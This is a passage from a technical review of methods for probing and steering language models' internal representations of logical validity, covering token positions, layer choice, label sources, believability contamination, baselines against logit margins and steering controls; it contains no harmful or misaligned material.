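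Very different directions can therefore separate the classes equally well. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the models that Villuri and colleagues tested, the cosine similarity between $u$ and the difference of means was only 0.19 to 0.26. Yet for Qwen3-4B, d′ was 3.74 along both $u$ and the trained probe's direction. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 1.72 and 2.28, a moderate advantage for the probe.

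Logistic regression is usually better for measuring how much information about validity the activations contain. The difference of means is easier to interpret when comparing concepts, because a logistic probe may weight a dimension only because it cancels noise in another. The difference of means also tends to be closer to the best direction for *steering*, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations.

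### What each token can encode

Because activations cannot depend on later text, the order of the prompt determines what a probe could find at each position:

| Position | Premises first | Conclusion first |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the premises | the premises | the whole argument |
| Last token of the conclusion | the whole argument | the conclusion |
| Final prompt token | the argument and the question | the argument and the question |
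| Answer token | all of this and the model's answer | all of this and the model's answer |

When the premises come first, activations at the premise tokens can encode what the premises support, and perhaps a conclusion the model expects, but not whether the actual conclusion follows. In the proof trials, a valid conclusion and its foil have identical premises, so a probe that reads a premise token must give both the same score, and its AUC is exactly 0.5.

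The syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues would give a very different result because each kind of premise pair always has the same label. A probe on the last premise token could in principle reach an AUC of 1 by detecting whether anything follows from the premises, before the model has processed the conclusion. That information remains available at every later token, so a high AUC at the end of the prompt doesn't show that the model compared the premises with the conclusion.

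If the conclusion comes first, activations over it can encode its believability but nothing about the premises. This order is useful for measuring believability alone, but it may make the task harder for the model. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which was close to the models' accuracy without the passage.

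Ok and Lee attribute the 14.7-point gap to left-to-right processing. The model computes its activations over the options before it processes the passage, so it has to compare the two at the end of the prompt. Three results strongly support this explanation. The gap was almost zero in models whose tokens can draw on text in both directions. Repeating the options after the passage improved accuracy by 8.2 points, and replacing the options' activations with those from the passage-first prompt improved it by 6.0. A conclusion placed before its premises is also processed before the text it must be compared with, so repeating it after the premises should help too, though the study did not test such arguments.

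### The end of the conclusion

When the premises come first, the last token of the conclusion is the earliest point at which the model has processed the whole argument. If the question comes after the argument, neither the task nor the answer words have appeared yet, so a probe that finds validity at this token can't be detecting preparation for a particular answer word. A probe that doesn't find validity there is harder to interpret, because the model may not compute it until it processes the question. The prompt that Bertolazzi and colleagues used begins with the instruction to evaluate validity, so activations over the argument could already reflect the task.

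The full stop after the conclusion is a better place to read validity than the conclusion's last word. The full stop is the same token in every argument, but the last word may be "cats" in one and "canines" in another, so a probe trained on it could learn which words tend to go with which label.

It might seem enough to train a probe to recognise true statements and then apply it to conclusions that follow premises. An early study of this idea, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, shows why that is risky. The material included school science questions, each with a proposed answer and sometimes with premises that supported or contradicted it. The researchers ended each item with "is correct" in one version and "is incorrect" in another, read the activations at those words, and combined the two probe outputs:

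$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{incorrect}}\right).$$

Every item appears with both endings, so the final word cannot be used to predict which proposed answers are right. A logistic probe trained on Llama 2 7B without premises gave the answers an average probability of 0.50 with no premises, 0.78 after premises that entailed them and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. The direction the probe learned from isolated statements was therefore sensitive to context. But unrelated premises changed the probabilities about 0.9 times as much as the real premises did, and random characters changed them slightly more than the real premises did.

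Training with the real premises present reduced those two ratios to 0.58 and 0.52, which are still large for text that should have no effect. So a conclusion's position along a truth direction depends on its believability, its support from the premises, and the presence of other text. A validity study needs a probe trained on validity, with premises present, and a check that irrelevant premises don't produce the same score.

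### The final prompt token and the answer token

Most studies read the activation at the final prompt token, which comes after the argument and the question and is also where the model has to prepare its answer. In the last layer, a probe can do at least as well as the margin by learning the direction $u$. A high AUC at this token may mean that the activation encodes validity, that it encodes that the model is about to output "yes", or both.

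Research on harmfulness shows that a concept and the model's upcoming response can be read separately at different token positions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations at the end of a user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last prompt token grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

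An experimenter can separate validity from answer preparation by reversing the question. Suppose that the difference of means between valid and invalid arguments is $v + r$ when "yes" means valid, where $v$ comes from validity and $r$ from preparing "yes" instead of "no". If the question is "Is this invalid?" and the model answers accordingly, valid arguments now call for "no", and the difference becomes $v - r$. Then

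$$v = \frac{\Delta\mu_{\text{ordinary}} + \Delta\mu_{\text{reversed}}}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{\Delta\mu_{\text{ordinary}} - \Delta\mu_{\text{reversed}}}{2}.$$

This assumes that the two parts simply add and that the model understands the reversed question, which small models often don't. It also applies to a probe trained only on the ordinary question. If validity separates the classes by 1 standard deviation along the probe's direction and answer preparation separates them by 2, the ordinary AUC is 0.98. On the reversed question, the separation is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the AUC falls to 0.24, which would show that the high ordinary AUC came mostly from answer preparation.

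Reading the answer token is safe only when that token is the same on every trial. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every proof trial, so the token's identity carried no information, and Villuri and colleagues could use it. Qwen3-4B answered YES on some trials and NO on others, and was right 93.2% of the time, so a probe that only detected which word the model had written would have had an AUC of about 0.93. For the 4B and 8B models, the researchers therefore read the last input token and confirmed that the AUC before the first layer was exactly 0.5.

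### Choosing a layer

Villuri and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4, rose through the middle layers, and levelled off at 0.95–0.96 by layer 16. A probe that only recognised individual words at the position it read would not show this gradual rise. This pattern suggests that the model builds up the distinction over many layers, although the distinction could still partly depend on how natural the conclusion sounds without its premises.

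Trying every layer and reporting the best test result would exaggerate the AUC. To avoid this, the researchers held out one proof structure at a time and chose the layer using only the remaining 29. They chose layer 18 all 30 times, and the AUC was 0.964. Because the choice was so stable, skipping this precaution would have changed the AUC by at most 0.001. A study with fewer arguments or a less regular profile could not assume the difference would be this small.

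Different kinds of judgement become readable at different depths. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about city locations almost perfectly from layer 4. For single-operation sums, the AUC was still only about 0.65 at layer 12. If the same holds for arguments, the believability of a simple conclusion may be readable well before the argument's validity is. Comparing the two at one early layer would then make the model appear to represent only believability.

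Probes on early layers can also learn the wrong property. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC near zero on negated sentences, meaning it ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. Poulis and colleagues found that these layers mainly tracked a combination of truth and whether the sentence contained "not". Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated sentences. This is a serious risk for validity experiments, since syllogisms contain "no" and "some … not", and most of the foils in the proof trials add or remove a negation. Researchers should report the AUC separately for affirmative and negative conclusions at each layer.

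Being able to read a distinction from a layer also doesn't mean being able to change the answer there. Bertolazzi and colleagues could flip almost all of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts by adding validity directions to its activations in late layers, but almost none by adding them in early layers. In their plots of the activations, the classes also became separable only in the later layers. However, they used the model's verdicts as training labels, while Villuri and colleagues used the correct labels, so the two layer profiles describe slightly different things.

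### Correct labels or the model's own verdicts

A probe trained on correct labels shows whether information about validity is available in the activations, but the model may not use that information when it answers. A probe trained on the model's verdicts finds what distinguishes arguments the model classifies as valid from those it classifies as invalid, even when it classifies them wrongly. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the model's verdicts because they wanted to study what the model itself treats as valid.

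A probe cannot be trained on Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts for the proof trials, because none of those verdicts is "invalid". With correct labels, the probe reached 0.964 on the same trials. The choice of labels matters less for an accurate model, because its verdicts nearly match the correct labels, but the difference can still be visible on the trials it gets wrong. Qwen3-4B answered 82 proof trials wrongly, and a probe trained on correct labels from other proof structures was right on 63.4% of them. A probe that perfectly reproduced the model's verdicts would have been right on none.

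When a model has a belief bias, verdict labels also bring believability into the validity direction. Here are the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid and invalid when it answered at once, calculated from the published accuracies:

| | Called valid (169) | Called invalid (215) |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are valid | 76% | 16% |
| Share with a believable conclusion | 67% | 38% |

The two groups differ by 60 percentage points in validity and by 30 in believability. Suppose that each property shifts the activation by the same distance, and that the two shifts are perpendicular. The difference of means is then 0.60 times the validity shift plus 0.30 times the believability shift, and its cosine with the believability direction is

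$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.30^2}} \approx 0.45.$$

The cosine would be zero with correct labels, because half of the valid and half of the invalid arguments in the full dataset have believable conclusions. Two separate properties can therefore appear to share a direction only because the labels came from a biased judge.

### How similar the validity and believability directions are

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the believability and validity directions. They took the believability direction from a separate task in which the model judged single statements "true" or "false", and the validity direction from syllogisms it judged "valid" or "invalid". They computed each direction as the difference between the two classes' mean activations at the last token before the answer, grouping examples by the model's verdicts. They then averaged the cosine over the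 layers where adding the direction flipped more than 75% of verdicts.

For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine was between 0.48 and 0.64, whether the models answered at once or after reasoning. As controls, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for two unrelated judgements: whether a request was harmful, and whether one noun was a *hypernym* of another (a broader category, as "dogs" is for "labradors") or a *hyponym* (a narrower one). The cosines were 0.10 to 0.13 for one control and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

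They then tested whether greater similarity goes with more belief bias, using 57 combinations of model and prompt from all ten models. The regression predicted the content-effect score from the cosine similarity and from whether the model answered at once or reasoned first, with a separate baseline for each model. The coefficient for similarity was 0.557 ($p = 0.017$, 95% interval 0.100 to 1.014), so a 0.1 increase in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the score. Answering at once went with a score 0.188 higher than reasoning first.

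Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility, and that this helps explain their belief bias. But the bias could also produce the apparent conflation. A more biased model's "valid" class contains a larger share of believable conclusions, which shifts the validity direction towards believability, as in the calculation above. Repeating the regression with directions trained on correct labels would remove this problem.

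Biased labels cannot explain all of the similarity, though. After reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts were almost all correct, so the calculation predicts a cosine of only 0.04, but the measured similarity was at least 0.48. Across all ten models, belief bias was much lower after reasoning than in immediate answers, but the similarity did not differ significantly ($p = 0.625$). The two directions must share something else that can persist when belief has little influence on the verdict.

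### A shared direction for affirmative answers

The direction may reflect the answer the model is about to give. "Valid" and "true" are both affirmative, and the researchers read the activations just before the model writes one of these words or its opposite. They also averaged only over layers where the direction strongly influenced the answer, and preparation for the answer should be most visible in those layers.

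The controls rule out format and vocabulary as explanations for the high cosine. All four tasks ask for one of two words in a similarly built prompt, and the hypernym task uses the same nouns as the syllogisms. The prompts also all tell the model to give one label if a condition holds and the other "otherwise". The labels for when the condition holds are "valid", "true", "hypernym" and "harmful", but the harmlessness direction points towards "harmless". A shared signal that the condition holds would therefore make the similarity positive for hypernymy and negative for harmlessness. The observed values are small, so any such signal is weak.

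But the controls leave open the possibility that "valid" and "true" share a direction because both mean something like "yes". Neither control pair contains an affirmative answer in the ordinary sense. "Hypernym" doesn't express agreement any more than "hyponym" does, and calling a request "harmless" approves of it without agreeing that any claim is true.

Research on judgements of fact suggests how this could happen. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models and traced 53% to 57% of the margin in true/false verdicts to one or two *neurons*, the individual units inside a layer. In Llama 3 8B it was a single neuron. If the same neurons also contributed to "valid", the two directions would share a component, but the study did not test validity verdicts.

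Validity and believability might also overlap because the model represents both as forms of a more general "good". *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found a similar overlap between morality and grammaticality. Across 68 sentences written to vary the two qualities independently, human ratings of them correlated at only 0.05, but the sentences' positions along the two corresponding directions in Qwen2.5-7B correlated at up to 0.75. The low similarity between validity and harmlessness is evidence against a single direction for everything good, but validity, truth and grammaticality might still share a sense of "correct".

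Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that adding the believability direction could flip validity verdicts, and that adding the validity direction could flip believability verdicts. This shows that the directions affect the answer, but a shared direction for affirmative answers would have the same effect.

A better control would keep the answer words and change the question. For example, the model could judge "Dogs are a broader category than labradors" as "true" or "false". If the resulting direction were also about 0.5 similar to the validity direction, the affirmative answer would probably explain the similarity. If the similarity stayed near 0.1, the case for a specific link between validity and believability would be much stronger. Reversing the questions in both original tasks would test the same thing without a new concept.

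### How the direction changes with the prompt

Adding an instruction can change the direction a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular, and changes in the final punctuation did not explain the difference. Probes trained with differently worded instructions learned closely matching directions.

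Instructions also helped probes transfer between subjects. A probe trained on sums with two operations separated true from false statements about cities poorly without an instruction, but its average AUC was 0.96 with one. The two subjects have little in common except that the model has to call each statement correct or incorrect. The instruction may have improved transfer by making the model prepare that answer, though it might also have changed how the model assesses the statement.

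*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives the most precise figures, though for a different concept, whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair gave a difference-of-means direction, with identical task text throughout. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. These figures use activations averaged over the prompt, but the contrast was almost as large at the last token alone (0.98 against 0.35).

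Stability across items is weak evidence of stability across prompts. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, although a single task was enough to recover a framing's direction almost exactly. A validity study could likewise find the same direction in both halves of its arguments and still have measured something specific to its question.

The figure of 0.37 probably overstates the problem for validity. In Noël's design, one framing defines each class, so changing a framing changes one class and not the other. In a validity experiment, valid and invalid arguments come with the same question. If a new question adds the same vector $q$ to every activation, it cancels:

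$$(\mu_1 + q) - (\mu_0 + q) = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

The only changes that remain are those that affect valid and invalid arguments differently. These can still be large, as Poulis and colleagues found with true and false statements that also shared the same instruction.

Experimenters can measure how wording affects a validity probe by training one under each of several wordings and testing it on activations from the others. The AUC after transfer is more informative than the cosine similarity between probe directions, because two directions with a low cosine may still rank the arguments equally well. The tests should include at least one reversed question, where "yes" means invalid. Otherwise, a probe that detects only whether the model is about to say "yes" would transfer perfectly.

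## Checking that a probe reads validity

A probe trained to separate valid from invalid arguments will use anything in the activations that goes with the labels, including a recurring proof pattern or a conclusion that sounds odd by itself. Villuri and colleagues checked several such alternatives for Qwen3-0.6B on the proof trials:

| Measurement | Information available | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, unseen proof structures | premises and conclusion | 0.964 |
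| Word overlap | words shared by conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
| Outside text encoder | a general-purpose summary of the text | 0.642 |
| Probe, right premises | premises and conclusion | 0.962 |
| Probe, premises removed | conclusion only | 0.817 |
| Probe, premises swapped | conclusion and irrelevant premises | 0.828 |

The drop from 0.962 to about 0.82 is the main evidence that the probe uses the premises. But 0.82 is still far above chance, so the conclusions alone contain a good deal of information about validity.

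### Unseen proof structures and simpler baselines

The researchers trained a probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each structure had been held out once. Each structure accounts for 40 trials, so a random split of trials would have put most versions of every structure in the training data. A probe could then have learned, say, that one structure's valid conclusions always take the form "X and Y" and its foils the form "X and not Y". The AUC was at least 0.90 for every held-out structure.

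Trials with the same structure resemble each other, so the 1,200 trials provide less evidence than 1,200 unrelated arguments would. The 95% interval of 0.950 to 0.976 therefore comes from resampling whole structures instead of single trials.

For the syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues, the equivalent precaution is to hold out whole kinds of premise pair. Holding out only sets of nouns would leave all 64 kinds in the training data, and because each kind has a single label, the probe could memorise the label for each kind.

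Small datasets need a further check, because a probe with thousands of weights can score above 0.5 by luck. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with a baseline from shuffled labels. On problems with made-up direction words, the probe scored 0.68 and the shuffled baseline 0.615, so most of the probe's margin above 0.5 was unrelated to the correct answers. Villuri and colleagues also shuffled the labels within each structure, and their result passed this check easily ($p \le 0.001$).

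Two baselines predict validity from the text without using the model. Word overlap reached 0.759, and it works because an edit can add a word to the conclusion that doesn't appear in the premises. The outside encoder, a separate model that turns text into 768 numbers, did worse than word overlap. Both scored below the probe that had only the conclusion, so they underestimate how well surface cues in the text predict validity. Beating them is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found more than those cues.

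Villuri and colleagues also describe a probe trained on Qwen3-0.6B that reads validity from Phi-3.5-mini's activations with an AUC of 0.990, and conclude that the computation is common to different models. But the same probe weights can't fit both models, because an activation has 1,024 numbers in Qwen and 3,072 in Phi. The figure probably comes from a new probe trained on Phi's own activations, which would show that Phi also encodes validity, but not that it does so in the same way. To transfer probes between models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between two models' activations on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes.

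### Why negated conclusions give themselves away

Most foils in the main set turn an assertion into a denial or the reverse. If valid conclusions are mostly assertions, a probe can do well by detecting negation. Suppose that a share $f$ of the foils and a share $t$ of the valid conclusions contain a negation. Scoring every conclusion without one above every conclusion with one gives

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + f - t).$$

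With $f = 0.8$ and $t = 0.1$, that is 0.85, without using any of the premises. A denial can also sound less natural than the assertion it came from, which strengthens the clue.

The rule-generated foils allow a comparison between types of edit. On foils that negate the main clause, the probe reached 0.933 without premises. On role swaps, which exchange who does what to whom, it reached only 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. "The client notifies the server" and "the server notifies the client" contain the same words, and either could be true. A swapped sentence may still sound slightly strange, which could explain why 0.592 is above chance. There were also only 46 role-swapped foils, so the standard error is at least 0.04.

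AUCs cannot simply be subtracted to find out how much the premises contribute, but a rough estimate is possible with d′. An AUC of 0.962 corresponds to a d′ of 2.51 and an AUC of 0.817 to a d′ of 1.28. If the scores are normally distributed and the two sources of information are independent, their squared d′ values add up, and the premises contribute

$$\sqrt{2.51^2 - 1.28^2} \approx 2.16,$$

which corresponds to an AUC of 0.94. The role swaps, where the conclusion reveals little, give 0.91 by the same method. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the probe would still work well on proofs whose conclusions contained no clues.

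The probe works better on some kinds of foil than others. With the premises present, the AUC was 0.994 for negations but between 0.76 and 0.81 for foils that replace one named thing with another. The overall AUC of 0.964 therefore depends on the mix of edits, and would have been lower with more replaced names. Weighting each type of edit equally gives an average of 0.900.

Swapping in another argument's premises is a useful control alongside removing them. Removal makes the prompt much shorter and leaves the question with no argument to refer to, which alone could change the activations. Swapping keeps the prompt in its usual form. The two controls give similar results here, 0.828 and 0.817, so losing the original premises seems to matter more than the unusual prompt.

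It is better to design the clue out of the material. Four simple arguments from the rule "If it is raining, the street is wet" show how:

| | Affirmative conclusion | Negative conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | It is raining, so the street is wet. | The street is not wet, so it is not raining. |
| **Invalid** | The street is wet, so it is raining. | It is not raining, so the street is not wet. |

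*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses a set of items in which negation in the conclusion does not predict validity. The set builds on these four forms and also varies whether the second half of the rule is affirmative or negative. Its 10,720 items fall into four groups of 2,680, one for each combination of the rule's polarity and validity.

### A probe that also responds to believability

A probe's score can have a perfect AUC for validity and still depend on whether the conclusion is believable. Let $T$ be 1 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones, and $N$ be 1 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones. The scores $T$ and $T + 0.5N$ both rank every valid argument above every invalid one, but only the second depends on believability.

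Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured this kind of contamination for other concepts (the "validity" in the title is that of a measurement, not of an argument). One probe had to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the unwanted influence, or *nuisance*, was praise for the food. The measure compares the effect of changing only the nuisance with the effect of changing the target:

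$$\text{nuisance sensitivity} = \frac{\text{mean change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{mean difference in score between the classes of } T}.$$

Klein trained probes on data in which the target and the nuisance agreed 90% of the time. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the target was service and the nuisance was food. Probes with statistically equivalent AUCs had sensitivities to the nuisance from 0.54 to 0.83, so rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. For probes that told surgeons from nurses, with gender as the nuisance, sensitivities ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. The probe with the highest AUC was not reliably the least contaminated.

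The training data caused most of the problem. When target and nuisance agreed only half the time, as they would by chance, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, though some remained for the restaurant reviews.

This is another reason to use balanced cells and correct labels when training a validity probe. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-32B's own verdicts would learn from data in which the label and believability agree about 65% of the time. In Klein's closest condition, with 70% agreement, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54 for the restaurant reviews and 0.01 to 0.14 for the occupations. The contamination could therefore be anywhere from negligible to serious, and has to be measured.

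Syllogisms are well suited to measuring a probe's sensitivity to content. An experimenter can keep the form of an argument and replace its nouns so that a true conclusion becomes a false one. This leaves validity unchanged, so any consistent change in the probe's score comes from the content. Dividing that change by the average difference in score between valid and invalid arguments gives the sensitivity. Klein needed AI judges to check that each edit had left the target property unchanged, but syllogisms don't need this check because their logical form determines their validity.

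If the sensitivity is high, the experimenter can remove the directions along which believability varies within each class and then train the probe. Klein's version of this lowered the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 for occupation and gender, with almost no loss in AUC.

### Grid paths

Villuri and colleagues designed their maze task so that a probe couldn't judge validity from the conclusion alone. The premises give an ant's moves, and the conclusion gives its final position. For example, "3 units left" and "2 units up" take the ant from the origin to (−3, 2). Every foil, or false conclusion, is the true final position of another path with the same number of moves, so each position occurs equally often in correct conclusions and foils. Without the premises, the probe's AUC was 0.500, which is chance.

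| Path length | Trials | Conclusion only | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 1,300 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 1,600 | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES on every trial, for both short and long paths. The probe found a moderate signal for short paths and very little for long ones, so the method does not always produce a high AUC when a model answers badly. The short-path signal was clearest at layer 18, as was the signal for the proofs.

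An AUC of 0.704 does not show that the model worked out the ant's position. For the path above, a foil such as (1, −1) is on the wrong side of the origin, so a model that registered only "left" could reject it. Foils one unit from the true position would test whether the activations contain the position itself, but they would need the same balancing to keep the conclusion uninformative.

### What the probe adds to the margin

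A probe that beats the printed answer may only be recovering what the model's logits already show. The fairer comparison is with the margin on the same trials:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Difference | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval | 0.057–0.096 | 0.001–0.019 | 0.000–0.019 |

The 0.6B model's printed answers are all the same, so their AUC is 0.5. The probe reaches 0.964, and the margin achieves about five sixths of that improvement without any training.

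The difference shrinks with model size partly because the margin makes fewer errors in larger models, which leaves less to improve. At 8B, the margin puts 2.0% of valid–invalid pairs in the wrong order and the probe 1.1%, which is still a reduction of nearly half. However, the probe also gets some trials wrong that the model gets right. It corrected 52 of Qwen3-4B's 82 errors, but its overall accuracy was only 95.0% against the model's 93.2%, so it must have added about 30 errors of its own.

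Part of the probe's 0.076 advantage over the margin may come from its training, because a probe trained on foils can learn that conclusions with a negation are usually foils in this dataset. There is no reason to expect the model's margin to reflect this pattern. Computing the advantage for role swaps alone would be a better test. The short grid paths provide cleaner evidence because their conclusions contain no clues, and there the probe's advantage was larger, at 0.118.

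The researchers read the 0.6B model at a different token from the other two, so the fall from 0.076 to 0.010 is not purely an effect of size.

### Three diagnoses

For a model whose answers are at chance, Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to distinguish three failures:

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | high | high | moving the threshold restores accuracy |
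| Verdict present but not read out | near 0.5 | high | only access to the activations recovers the verdict |
| No verdict detectable | low | low | neither remedy helps |

On the proofs, Qwen3-0.6B's main problem was a wrong threshold. As that diagnosis predicts, fitting a single threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's remaining advantage falls under the second diagnosis, and the long grid paths are an example of the third. A real case can fit more than one row, and the reversed A/B labels, with a margin AUC of 0.03, fit none.

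"No verdict detectable" is the diagnosis most likely to be wrong, because it depends on the readout. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an extreme example from a different readout, the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output weights to activations from inside the model. Adding a vector at layer 4 made a Llama model name the capitals of countries with 88% accuracy, but the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens only 6% of the time. Under the third diagnosis, the model may still be able to solve the task by writing out the moves one by one, which would let it do calculations that it doesn't do while processing the prompt.

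These results limit the popular claim that language models know more than they say. On the proofs, the claim is true of Qwen3-0.6B's printed answers but mostly false of its logits. Anyone with access to the logits can recover most of the distinction between valid and invalid proofs without a probe, so it would be misleading to call that information hidden. A study that reports a probe beating a model's answers should therefore also report how well the logit margin does.

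The limit may not apply to other kinds of knowledge. Earlier work on factual questions, which Villuri and colleagues cite, found a relative gap of 40% between scores from activations and scores from token probabilities. Recalling a fact differs from checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt. Also, all the models in the proof study have at most 8 billion parameters.

### Flipping verdicts in late layers

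None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe reads. To test that, experimenters change the activation and see whether the answer changes. Bertolazzi and colleagues added their unscaled validity vector $v$ when the model would have answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model would have answered "valid". They defined *steering power* as the share of arguments for which this changes the answer. In Qwen2.5-32B's late layers, steering power was close to 1 for both validity and believability.

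Near-total flips in the last layers sound impressive, but they follow almost automatically from the way the researchers computed the vector. In the last layer, leaving aside the final rescaling, the margin is $u \cdot h$, so adding $v$ raises it by $u \cdot v$. Since $v$ is the mean activation of arguments called valid minus that of arguments called invalid,

$$u \cdot v = \bar m_{\text{called valid}} - \bar m_{\text{called invalid}}.$$

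If the two mean margins are 3 and −3, adding the vector raises every margin by 6. An argument with a margin of −5 ends up at 1, so the model's answer flips. Only arguments with margins below −6 would still have negative margins. The same would happen with any two groups defined by the model's answers, whatever the question. So a steering power near 1 in the last layer is not evidence that the vector represents validity in particular.

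The argument is weaker for earlier layers, because later layers can amplify, ignore or reinterpret the change. High steering power well before the final layer would be more informative, and it would help to know at which layer the answer word no longer explains that power.

The same reasoning applies to *cross-steering*, in which the believability vector flips validity verdicts and the validity vector flips true/false verdicts. Suppose the believability vector is as long as the validity vector, has a cosine of 0.5 with it, and affects the margin only through the part they share. It would then move the margins above by 3 instead of 6, enough to flip about half of the verdicts. Cross-steering could therefore occur even if the shared part only prepares the model to output affirmative words.

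Reversing the question would help to show whether the vector changes the model's judgement or only makes the word "yes" more likely. An experimenter could compute the vector from the question "Is this valid?", answered with yes or no, and add it while the model answers "Is this invalid?" If the vector makes the model judge the argument more valid, the answer should move towards "no". If it only promotes the word "yes", the answer should move towards "yes". This test works only if the model answers the reversed question correctly without the vector.

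Another option is to change the activation at the full stop after the conclusion, in a prompt where the question comes last. The model has not yet processed the answer words there, so any flip in its answer would have to come from how it later uses the altered argument. If the answer did not flip, the result would be harder to interpret, as with a failed probe at that token.

Replacing activations has the same ambiguity as adding vectors. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* copied activations from an original problem into an equivalent version that the model had answered differently. Doing this in late layers often restored the original answer. According to the paper, this doesn't rule out errors at an earlier stage, because a late activation already contains the results of everything before it.

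### When steering is weak

*When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, September 2026) reports a much less favourable result. Validity could be decoded almost perfectly from the activations, but steering had weak effects that were not specific to the validity direction. Klein cites the study as evidence that a probe can accurately decode information the model doesn't use.

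This need not contradict the near-total flips in Qwen2.5-32B, because the effect of steering depends on the layer. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found almost no effect in early layers. A study that steers at the layer where a probe first reads validity well could miss the layers where steering works.

The source of the labels can matter even more. With correct labels, the last-layer calculation gives the difference in mean margin between valid and invalid arguments, rather than between arguments the model calls valid and invalid. For Qwen3-0.6B on the proofs, that difference is about 0.8 logits, while the average margin is about 2.9. Subtracting the vector once would therefore leave nearly every answer at YES, even though a probe on the same model decodes validity with an AUC of 0.964. Steering can thus have a negligible effect on answers despite near-perfect decoding, simply because the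 threshold is in the wrong place. Measuring the change in margin as well as the flips would reveal this.

A trained probe's direction can also steer worse than a difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the two, each at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Without this control, a direction can seem more effective merely because the experimenter applied it more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing were.

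Testing whether an effect is specific to the validity direction requires comparing it with the effect of another vector. Steering power counts every flip, including any that another vector would have caused, so the two studies' main results measure different things. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, but any direction that affects the answer word will have a larger effect than this control. In 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with $u$. If the validity direction's cosine with $u$ is 0.2, as in the models that Villuri and colleagues tested, a random vector moves the margin only about 7% as much.

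Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a tougher control, a direction fitted to scrambled labels. The prompts contained a sentence claiming that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and the experiments tested whether a model's later explanation drew on its representation of that cue. In the strongest case, a direction for the cue had a clearly larger effect than a matched random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the cue had named.

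For validity, the equivalent is to assign "valid" and "invalid" at random, compute the vector again, and scale it to the same length. Eftekharizadeh also recommends checking how much each vector actually changes the activations, since equal length does not guarantee equal changes under every method of intervention. The effect that counts as specific is the difference:

$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta(\text{validity direction}) - \Delta(\text{scrambled-label direction}).$$

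A direction for an unrelated yes/no judgement would be a useful additional control, because it would also contain any general preparation for "yes".

A report of a weak effect should include the smallest effect that the experiment could have detected. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of when readable information starts to influence a model's behaviour, does this for every model size. Its threshold for treating an effect as practically zero rises from 0.004 in a model with 160 million parameters to 0.033 in one with 12 billion, so "no effect" is a weaker claim about the larger model.

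Until both methods are applied to the same model, arguments and layers, with the same controls, the two results show only that language models' activations contain a good deal of information about validity and that changing late activations can change the verdict. Nobody has yet shown that the direction a probe finds is the one the model uses to judge whether a conclusion follows.

### Directions that are read and directions that are used

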